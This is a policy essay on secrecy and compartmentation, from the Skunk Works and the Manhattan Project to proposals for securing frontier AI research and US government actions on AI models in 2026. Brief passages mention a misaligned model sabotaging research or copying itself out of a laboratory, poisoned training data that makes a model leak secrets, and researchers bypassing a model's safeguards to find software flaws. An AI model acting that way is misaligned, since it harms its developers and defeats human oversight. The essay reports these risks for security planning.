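Johnson ran the Skunk Works by 14 rules, which grew out of a wartime jet project and took their final form in the 1950s. FoAM's *The 14 Rules of Skunk Works*, a copy of Lockheed's own list, and Michigan Tech give the wording of several. The main ideas were:

- The manager has almost complete control of the program and reports to a senior executive.
- The company and the military customer each run the project from a small, strong office.
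- The team has 10 to 25 percent of the usual number of people.
- Engineers write few reports but record important work thoroughly.
- The two offices talk every day and trust each other, which cuts down on letters.
- Security measures strictly control outsiders' access.

Johnson's team began the jet project, the XP-80, in 1943. According to Rich's *Clarence Leonard (Kelly) Johnson*, 23 engineers and 103 mechanics finished the prototype in 143 days. Rich writes that the agreement allowed 90 days, but also that Johnson finished 37 days early, which would fit a deadline of 180 days.

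Only one of the 14 rules, the thirteenth, is about security, and an open program could follow nearly all the others. *Managing Lockheed's Skunk Works* quotes Johnson as saying, "What the Skunk Works does is secret. How it does it is not." He had spent years urging others to adopt his methods and complained that they seldom did. Competitors found it hard to keep their teams small and their paperwork short, even though many had secret programs too.

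Johnson wanted people inside the security perimeter to talk to each other. Rich recalls that Johnson urged his staff to ask a lot of questions and report mistakes immediately, and had a standing 25-cent bet with anyone who disagreed with him. This was nearly the opposite of compartmentation. On the A-12 Avenger, by contrast, two companies had to build one aircraft while withholding technology from each other.

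Secrecy probably helped Johnson indirectly, because it gave him a reason to turn away visitors and officials who would have asked for more reports. An open program could have the same freedom, but its manager would have to defend that freedom against everyone who wanted a say.

The evidence therefore suggests that small teams and delegated authority were the main causes of the speed. It is not conclusive, because Rich was Johnson's successor and admirer, and nobody has compared the Skunk Works with an equally small team doing similar work without secrecy.

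### The Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in his memoir that each man should know everything he needed to do his job and nothing else. He thought this made the work faster as well as more secure, because it kept scientists focused on their own problems.

One episode at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, supports him. The project enriched uranium there in machines called calutrons. Young women, many of them just out of high school, watched the dials and adjusted the controls without knowing what the machines made. Kenneth Nichols, an Army engineer who worked under Groves, recalled that in a production race they beat the scientists who had developed the calutrons. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. The race does not show that ignorance helped, since operators who knew the purpose could have followed the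 same instructions, but their ignorance evidently did little harm.

At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, director Robert Oppenheimer resisted compartments and held a weekly colloquium where scientists could discuss problems from across the laboratory. Groves disliked it but let it continue. In 1944 the staff discovered that their plutonium bomb would not work as designed, and Oppenheimer moved much of the laboratory to a different approach. Scientists who already understood the wider problem could change jobs more easily.

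This openness helped spies too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was working for the Soviet Union, could learn about much more than his own calculations.

Groves's rule also created a danger at Oak Ridge, as the physicist Richard Feynman described in his memoir. His Los Alamos colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers handling uranium dissolved in water. Managers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and assumed smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a chain reaction. The radiation could have killed people nearby, though the solution would not have exploded like a bomb.

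Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain. If the Army objected, Feynman was to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how neutrons behaved. The Army agreed, and engineers redesigned parts of the plant. Until then, the people in charge of safety had been using the wrong limit and had not known enough physics to notice.

Feynman also gave a rare estimate of how much secrecy slowed the work. A group of young soldiers at Los Alamos ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission to tell them about the bomb. They began working at night and inventing better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months, about nine times the earlier rate. The improvement can't all be attributed to the explanation, because Feynman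 had also just taken over the group and the problems may have varied in difficulty. But some of it probably can, because people who know the purpose of a task can find better ways to do it.

### What two commissions found

In 1993 the defense secretary and the CIA's director set up the Joint Security Commission to design a simpler and cheaper security system. In the *Classification Management* chapter of its report, *Redefining Security* (1994), the commission counted more than 100 special access programs in the Department of Defense and over 300 SCI compartments.

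Each special access program manager could set separate security rules. The commission found two military services and the Department of Energy working on the same technology. One service classified it top secret, put it in a special access program and required guards authorized to use deadly force. The other service also used a special access program but classified the work only secret, and the Department of Energy used ordinary secret classification. The three managers knew about each other's programs but refused to agree on a common standard. A spy would presumably have targeted the least protected program, so the extra spending on the other two added little security.

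The commission thought managers also protected too much within each program. One general compared this to using a hundred players to guard every blade of grass on a baseball field, when four could protect home plate.

Even staff who already had clearances had trouble moving between programs. The commission's chapter on costs, *Understanding Security Costs*, describes a contractor that needed to move 170 cleared employees to a Defense Intelligence Agency contract. The agency demanded new personal histories and judged every case again. After six months it had processed 32 people. At that rate, the whole group would have taken more than two and a half years.

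The same chapter estimated direct security costs as a share of a program's total operating costs.

| Type of program | Direct security costs |
|---|---:|
| Unclassified | 0.5–1% |
| Acknowledged or ordinary classified | 1–3% |
| Unacknowledged | 3–10% |

On these figures, security for a program that costs $1 billion to run would cost $10 million to $30 million if the program were acknowledged and $30 million to $100 million if it were not. One manager guessed that security's share of the cost could reach 40 percent. The estimates leave out the costs of delay and duplicated research, which the commission thought might be much larger.

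Cover added to the expense. One contractor had 200 telephones that hid its links to the government, alongside more than 300 secure ones. Another contractor's staff had to take indirect routes to Boston and change planes so that nobody would connect the company with the site they were visiting.

A second commission, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in 1997. *Rethinking Classification*, a chapter of its report, put the number of Defense Department special access programs at about 150, down from 200 in the late 1980s. SCI compartments had fallen from about 800 to 300. Neither count included the many sub-compartments.

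The earlier commission had called for a single set of security rules, but the Pentagon still let managers choose which rules to apply. A contractor's security officer showed Moynihan's commission a thick stack of forms from different programs, many of which asked employees for the same information. The Department's 2025 security manual now sets common rules for its special access programs, so some of this criticism is out of date. Contractors' long waits for clearances in 2026 suggest that delays persist despite the common rules.

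### What the government spends on secrecy

For years the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) published an estimate of what agencies spent on classification. The total for fiscal 2010 was $10.17 billion, according to the National Coalition for History. That figure left out the CIA and several other intelligence agencies.

The government spent more than $18.39 billion on classification in fiscal 2017, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that contractors spent another $1.5 billion and that the government's costs had almost doubled since 2009.

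The office then stopped publishing a total. In the *2018 Report to the President*, issued in August 2019, ISOO's director said he had dropped the usual statistics because the office needed more uniform and accurate ways to collect them.

Later figures show why he was worried. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022 and just under $300 million in 2023. ISOO's *Report for Fiscal Year 2023* (2024) concluded that agencies were probably counting differently each year and called the process "useless." In 2024 the reported amount rose to $983 million. If agencies cannot count this one item consistently, the old totals were probably rough too. Those totals also covered all classified work, so they do not show what special access programs cost.

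### Why programs multiply

A special access program gives its manager control over who can see the work. Many people told the Joint Security Commission that officials created programs partly to build a team of specialists, simplify purchasing and limit oversight. Johnson wanted these freedoms, so a manager with no exceptional secret to protect may still want a special access program.

Officials could also restrict access without creating a formal program. The commission found offices using labels such as "limited distribution" on military plans, and using compartments and secrecy agreements much like those of a special access program. Defense officials argued that a plan was not a "program," so these restrictions did not go through the senior reviews that a special access program requires.

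Status is another incentive. Moynihan's commission noted that many officials had held the authority to classify information simply because it was a mark of importance. Almost 60,000 people had this authority in the early 1970s, but fewer than 5,400 did by 1995.

Managers have little reason to close a program. They may take the blame if they relax the controls and a secret leaks, while keeping the controls mostly hurts taxpayers and engineers elsewhere who unknowingly repeat the work. The Joint Security Commission found that some managers would not open their programs even after outside researchers had made comparable advances. Industry representatives told Moynihan's commission that security budgets in many special access programs seemed to have no limit.

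The number of programs fell after the Cold War, and agencies opened some compartments that had seemed essential. Starting in 1995, they released about 95 percent of the pictures from one class of reconnaissance satellite at the secret level, where far more military users could see them.

### Space systems that commanders could not plan with

The Joint Security Commission warned in 1994 that commanders often did not know about secret weapons they might need. Others were briefed, but under restrictions so tight that they could not use the information in their plans. One senior officer said the military treated some weapons as pearls too precious to wear. During the 1991 Gulf War, an officer regularly flew two captains to American bases in Europe to have intelligence released from its compartments, and they carried back as much paper as they could.

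Thirty years later, space commanders had a similar complaint. The Space Force typically made a new satellite or technology program either unclassified or a special access program, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon rewrites space classification policy to improve info-sharing*. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How DOD’s Overhaul of Space Classification Will Help Operations, Industry, Allies*, Brigadier General Davin Pepper, a senior officer in Space Operations Command, said he needed to include new systems early in a campaign plan, but special access rules hindered this. The head of a General Atomics division said in the same article that companies were waiting a long time for officials to approve secure rooms.

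The space classification policy announced in January 2024 requires a technical reason for special access. John Plumb, the assistant secretary in charge of space policy, wanted to move programs down to top secret so that more of the military, and eventually allies, could use them. He was not trying to make them public, and the policy itself is classified, as Breaking Defense reported. It set minimum classifications for various kinds of information and left each service to review its own programs, so much of the decision stays with the organizations that imposed the restrictions. Most Space Force satellites were still under the old restrictions in May 2024.

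Sharing information with allies remained a concern. *Space Force wargame could inform framework for allied info sharing* (Albon, 2025) describes a two-week exercise on what the Space Force might need ten years later.

In September 2026 the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, announced that the Space Force had put weapons in orbit. No Pentagon official had confirmed this before, according to DefenseScoop's *Meink* (2026). The Space Force's new chief, General Douglas Schiess, said Russian and Chinese advances had led to the disclosure (Novelly, *‘It was time’ to admit US has weapons in orbit*, 2026). The announcement is therefore weak evidence that the 2024 policy worked, and it does not show that planners and allies have the details they need.

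In June 2022 the White House began reviewing classification across the government, including special access programs. The review had produced no new policies by the end of 2024, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), although the Pentagon had reorganized its own programs in the meantime.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Work divides well when someone can write down in advance what one group must deliver to another. The supplier of the radar jammer's cold plate, for example, needed only a specification. The calutron operators could follow fixed instructions because other people had already designed the machines and decided how to run them.

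Intelligence reports are often easy to divide too, because most readers need to know what a source said but not who the source is. The Joint Security Commission recommended putting details of the source above a "tear line" and the usable information below it, so that staff can share the lower part more widely. This fails if staff remove so much that the reader can no longer judge what to do.

Early design is harder to divide because the requirements are still changing. Maria Ortiz, the fictional engineer, did not know the current transmission pattern, so she could not suggest one that would be easier to cool. Research has a similar problem because an official who controls access has to predict which facts a scientist will need, and the most useful may be ones nobody expected to matter.

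Safety work is hard to compartment because a danger can come from a combination of facts that different groups hold. At Oak Ridge, the people handling the uranium and the people who understood neutrons worked in different places, and neither group could have found the danger alone. War planners also need information from across programs, since a commander has to decide how several weapons will work together. They may not need to know how a weapon works, but they need to know what it can do and when it will be ready.

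The same weapon can need different degrees of compartmentation at different times. Its designers benefit from open discussion at the start, while the factory can usually work from separate instructions once the design is settled. As the weapon approaches service, its testers, pilots and planners need broader access to information about it.

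## Could frontier AI research be divided into compartments?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A company that wanted to guard this work as the Pentagon guards a stealth aircraft would have to protect both model weights and algorithmic insights. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Algorithmic insights are techniques or design knowledge that significantly improve AI systems, such as a better way to select training data.

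Weights are very large files, often measured in terabytes, and a company can keep them on a few guarded machines. Insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centers, that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. A rival could not have learned how to manufacture the F-117's coating from a sample, but a competent AI engineer may need only those few lines to use the secret.

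A thief who steals a model's weights immediately has one working model. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterward, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

### RAND's study of insights

RAND, an American policy research organization, published a study of how to protect weights in 2024. Two years later Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended its method to insights and listed 44 ways to steal them. They carried over 38 from the earlier study and added six:

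- former employees who take knowledge with them;
- strangers who draw secrets out of researchers in conversation;
- surveillance from outside a building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- planting training data that makes a model give secrets away later.

Most of these are of little use for stealing weights, since nobody can recite terabytes of numbers over a drink.

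The study drew on 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. The experts judged which attackers could carry out each attack and how well various defenses would work. They were most worried about spying through people, and they thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, so the panel probably knew more about attacks than about how much the defenses would slow researchers.

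RAND's team then defined five security levels for insights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker.

| Level | Attacker and budget for one operation | How the company divides its research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur, up to $1,000 | No compartments |
| 2 | Skilled individual, up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know |
| 3 | Criminal group, up to $1 million, or an insider | Codeworded compartments with access lists |
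| 4 | Leading state agency, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | A top state's highest priority, up to $1 billion | Separate staff, buildings and suppliers |

At level 3, employees sign a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment, which resembles a read-in. At level 5, people in the most sensitive compartments can work in only one of them. They cannot work remotely, their travel is restricted, and they may have to live on site, much as the designers in Arzamas-16 did. Compartments also buy from different suppliers, so that a spy who corrupts one supplier does not reach every compartment.

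RAND's team did not recommend a level. They thought that many companies had probably reached the first two and that the top two might require government help.

### One training recipe

Suppose a laboratory's training team finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power. The data team must choose data that suits the method. Infrastructure engineers must keep thousands of chips running during training, and the evaluation team tests the result.

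Brass-Gershovich and colleagues trace a similar recipe through their levels. In their example, Dr. Chen, a data researcher, asks the training team how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data.

- **No compartments:** A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop.
- **Level 2:** Chen's manager asks the head of the training team, who shares only a summary.
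- **Level 3:** A researcher in the training compartment, ALPINE, writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. A monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two compartments.
- **Level 4:** Two people in ALPINE must approve the request. Chen's copy carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked.
- **Level 5:** Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Administrators without access to the technical content pass on her question, a security officer reviews the answer, and staff hand it over on removable media under a two-person rule.

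The next table shows how many people can read the full recipe in a hypothetical laboratory with 600 staff. In the open version of the laboratory, every employee can read internal research.

| Group | Staff | Open laboratory | Compartmented laboratory | What the others in the group receive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Training | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Data | 40 | 40 | 0 | Which data suits the recipe |
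| Infrastructure | 50 | 50 | 5 | Memory and network requirements |
| Evaluation | 30 | 30 | 0 | The finished model |
| Leaders and system administrators | 10 | 10 | 5 | Nothing |
| Everyone else | 450 | 450 | 0 | Nothing |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 30 | |

Five infrastructure engineers need the full recipe because they may have to read the code to find out why a training run has crashed.

Compartmentation cuts the number of people who know the recipe from 600 to 30. At the higher of the leak rates Grimes estimated from past scandals, the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year falls from about 14 percent to 0.7 percent. Those rates exclude hacking and discovery by outsiders.

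Another 115 people still know something about the recipe. The data team might work out part of the recipe from which data suits it best, just as Maria Ortiz could work out the jammer's power from its heat. But evaluators who have never seen the recipe may not know where to look if it accidentally teaches the model to cheat on tests. At Oak Ridge, too, the people responsible for safety lacked a fact that scientists elsewhere knew.

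### How much would it slow research?

RAND's panel disagreed sharply about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption. Participants from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded and soundproofed rooms essential against foreign governments, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

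Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to prepare AI companies for attacks by the most capable states. In a 2025 talk, she said government-style compartmentation would bring "prohibitive productivity costs." She also considered government clearances too slow for the industry and doubted top engineers would move to the desert.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, was more optimistic in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). He said that most work in a laboratory does not require direct access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would affect only small groups. His argument is a good one for weights but does not extend to insights, which researchers use all day. The 2026 RAND study, which Nevo co-authored, predicts that security and productivity will conflict more for insights than for weights.

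None of these experts gave a measurement of the lost productivity. Feynman's calculating group at Los Alamos is only one uncertain case, so the experts' forecasts for AI are informed guesses.

### The draft standard for Security Level 5

Security Level 5 (SL5) is RAND's highest grade of AI security, meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for it. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

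Under the draft, a laboratory would develop and use its protected models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines within that network that train and run the models. Only tested and digitally signed code could run in the enclaves. Researchers could try new code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights.

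Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave an enclave. This works because the weights are much larger than the answers a model produces. Thiergart and colleagues have not set a speed, but suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the limit is 1 million bits per second. Copying them out would take:

16 trillion / 1 million = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

A thief would have to use the entire connection for six months without anyone noticing. A one-page description of an insight, about 4 kilobytes, would take 0.03 seconds to send. The limit therefore barely protects insights, and a laboratory would have to protect them by isolating the network, vetting staff and dividing up knowledge.

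Many of the proposed measures resemble those of a special access program, with the company in the government's place.

| Measure | Special access program | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Government investigation and clearance | Company checks, scaled to five sensitivity levels |
| Admission | A government employee approves access | The company assigns each job a sensitivity level |
| Buildings | ICD 705 rooms accredited by an official | Rooms built to parts of ICD 705 and certified by the company |
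| Networks | Accredited networks with restricted files | No outside connections, and a cap on data leaving the enclaves |
| Two-person rules | Moving and destroying top secret documents | Handling weights and entering the most sensitive areas |
| Dividing knowledge | Umbrellas, compartments and sub-compartments | Mainly separating the weights from other research |

Company vetting would include a private version of the government's long security questionnaire. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest sensitivity level and every 13 months at the highest. It could use only the sources open to a private employer, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether those are enough to catch a spy sent by a major power.

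They also question whether a company can credibly certify its own secure rooms, a weakness much like that of carve-outs.

Other open questions are technical. Each enclave must stay in a single building, and staff must move large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. Chips with all the required security features may not be ready in time.

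### Researchers and AI agents who see everything

AI researchers often combine ideas from several areas, so RAND's team expects that limiting each person to one compartment would be particularly difficult. A laboratory could give a few senior researchers access to every compartment so that it could change direction, as Los Alamos did in 1944, but spies would then concentrate on recruiting those researchers.

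AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, create the same problem on a larger scale. A coding agent is most useful when it can read all of a company's code. If Chen asked it for help with her data, its answer might include part of the ALPINE recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier AI companies see this as a growing concern.

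A model trained on a company's internal documents may also repeat their contents to someone without access to them. RAND's level 2 therefore limits the use of insights as training data, and level 4 bans coding assistants that run on outside computers.

A company could treat each agent like an employee by admitting it to one compartment and logging what it reads. The company would also have to erase the agent's memory before moving it to another compartment. This would protect the recipe but stop the agent from connecting ideas across the laboratory, which may be one of its most valuable uses.

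The technical rules for such a system are still immature. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society for *AI Security Priorities* (2026). Participants ranked better ways to control what AI agents may do third in importance, behind a national policy to deter theft and better sharing of information about attacks. One author co-founded a company that develops tools for overseeing agents, a conflict of interest the paper discloses.

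An agent might also act against the company without help from a spy. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, pursuing goals its developers did not intend, could sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory. Many defenses against foreign states would also help against such a model, but their first draft contains none designed specifically for it. This is a serious gap because they expect that mainly laboratories close to automating AI research will use SL5. In such a laboratory, fewer people might need to know each insight, but agents would need access to a great deal.

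*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it. Keeping a dangerous model from the public does little to reduce this risk if the company that developed it still lets it work across internal systems.

### Secrets that last for months

An AI company usually wants to sell access to its models, and rivals can use that access to learn from them. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of another. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models. AI Frontiers reported that researchers have also extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions.

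Rivals can also learn from a product which ideas work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Competitors could see this idea in the product without stealing any code. Internal compartments cannot hide what customers see. Thiergart has asked whether a company could serve customers at all from an SL5 system.

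Rivals may also discover an insight independently. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months. A secret technique that halves it again is therefore worth about eight months of ordinary progress, which is about as long as a defense contractor's employee waits for a top secret clearance. By contrast, China did not field a stealth fighter until 34 years after the F-117 entered service.

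DeepSeek showed how quickly a rival can narrow the gap. Its V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The company's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research, so the saving was probably smaller than that figure implied.

Secrecy can slow a company more than it slows its rivals. If compartments slow a company's research by a quarter, it loses three months of progress a year, so secrecy increases its lead only if it delays rivals by more than three months a year.

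The case for secrecy is stronger if an insight would help someone build a weapon, and limiting its spread may be worthwhile even if the laboratory falls behind. RAND's team suggests that a company could separate such insights from general improvements. An ordinary improvement may be out of date before the company finishes building the secure rooms, so strict compartments make most sense for dangerous insights and for the few others that rivals are unlikely to find soon.

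### What laboratories do now

By mid-2025 OpenAI was dividing some of its research through a system called "tenting." SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the system limited each project's code, data and conversations to people who had been read into it. While OpenAI was developing the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, employees could discuss the work only with colleagues who had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection, and used fingerprint scans to control entry to sensitive areas.

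OpenAI began strengthening its security in 2024 and sped up the work after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Tenting resembles the compartments at RAND's level 3. The reports do not show how strictly staff followed the rules or whether OpenAI met that level's many other requirements.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing RAND's second security level and moving toward the third. She thought a few might have started on the fourth, while others were much further behind. Companies do not publish their levels, so this was her own judgment. She also pointed to a Google engineer who had taken more than 500 chip design documents from the company.

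OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the March 2026 draft. Thiergart's team is now building mock data centers for SL5, the highest level, in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a research training program. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach that level. A June 2026 presidential memorandum directed defense and intelligence agencies to offer AI companies help with vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

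These efforts may still come too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, warns that laboratories will probably not reach SL5 before AI can automate AI research. OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, the earliest year in the Task Force's target for SL5.

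## Could a government run frontier AI as a classified program?

Officials can put information in a special access program only if they are allowed to classify it, and most of a private AI company's information does not qualify. Under Obama's 2009 order on classification, the information must belong to the government, be under its control, or come from work done by or for it. A model that a company trains with its own money on its own chips normally meets none of these conditions.

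### Four legal routes

The simplest route is a contract. If the Pentagon pays an AI company to build a model for cyber operations, officials can classify the results because the work is done for the government. The company first needs a facility clearance, a finding that it can be trusted with classified work. A government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it, its senior managers need personal clearances, and it must limit any foreign influence over its business. AI companies that have taken money from Gulf state investment funds could find this last condition difficult to meet. A company can refuse the contract, and signing one does not make the rest of its research secret.

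Patent law lets the government impose secrecy on inventors it has never paid. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies review patent applications, and the patent office can order an inventor to keep the invention secret if an agency finds that publication would harm national security. Officials can renew the order every year. But the process generally starts with a patent application, and a company can keep a valuable training method as a trade secret instead of filing.

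Export controls restrict who may receive a technology without classifying it. The Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Americans can still share the technology with each other, so export controls do not impose need-to-know.

Only a new statute could make privately funded AI research secret across the industry. The obvious precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which made nuclear weapons information secret regardless of who discovered it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine how courts would treat such a law. They think Congress would have to pass it, because agencies cannot claim so large a power for themselves. They also think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights, so the government would find weights easier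 to restrict.

A ban on publishing research would be a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Judge Robert Warren accepted a similar argument in 1979 when he blocked Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, but that case concerned a specific weapon. The argument would be much harder to make about a technique that halves the cost of training a model.

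Researchers can also keep secrets without a law requiring it. Mark and Scher recount that the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues began withholding nuclear papers in 1940. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, rejected it and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar step on December 5, 2026, when they announced in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. This kind of secrecy is quick and needs no clearances, but it lasts only as long as every company that makes the discovery stays silent.

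### The June 2 order and its hidden framework

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

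Trump described the arrangement as voluntary and ruled out using the order to create a mandatory license. Just Security argued that he would have needed a statute to create one, and the order cites none.

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of dangerous hacking tasks might help attackers. But the administration also withheld the framework's rules. When officials announced in early August that the framework was finished, they would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

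On August 4 officials went through the framework with representatives of more than ten companies, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also reports that the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, and that officials said only the companies at the meeting would learn the details. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered.

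This secrecy affects competition as well as security. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only big companies have read the rules. A start-up cannot prepare for a review under rules it has not seen. Another critic, in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, objected that most laboratory staff have no clearance, so the people who build a model may not be allowed to know how the government judges it.

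### Help for private companies

Three days after the order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. Two of its instructions resemble parts of a special access program. It gave officials 90 days to plan advanced AI computing facilities "with the appropriate high security requirements" and 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. Those partnerships could include help with vetting staff, protecting data centers and testing defenses. The memorandum also called for a classified annex.

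The rest of the memorandum suggests that the administration was not planning a secret national laboratory. Trump told agencies to buy or adapt commercial models from several suppliers and to give them to national security staff without delay. Agencies may build their own models when a commercial product is unsuitable. The computing plan depends on funding from Congress, and companies may decline the offer of help. The administration's policy in 2026 was therefore to protect private laboratories and buy what they made.

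### The directive that took two models offline

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. On June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either version. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

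Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do the same things. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to the News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), so outsiders could not weigh the company's case against an official one.

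The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. Lutnick cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technology and a rule about foreign military intelligence.

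The weak point was the claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. A customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the weights or the code. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside export control, and Congress was considering a bill to control it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government's best reply is that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. Under the rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

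On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Three days later Lutnick let named partners, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. He wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The government withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

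The directive showed that officials can stop the sale of a frontier model within hours without classifying anything, but it did little to protect secrets. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5, though not a Canadian engineer at Anthropic.

It also put pressure on companies to comply with requests that were formally voluntary. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the August framework is voluntary in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on companies, though a company that refused would still have a good chance of winning in court.

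### Later steps

In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and strong internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the result as continued self-regulation.

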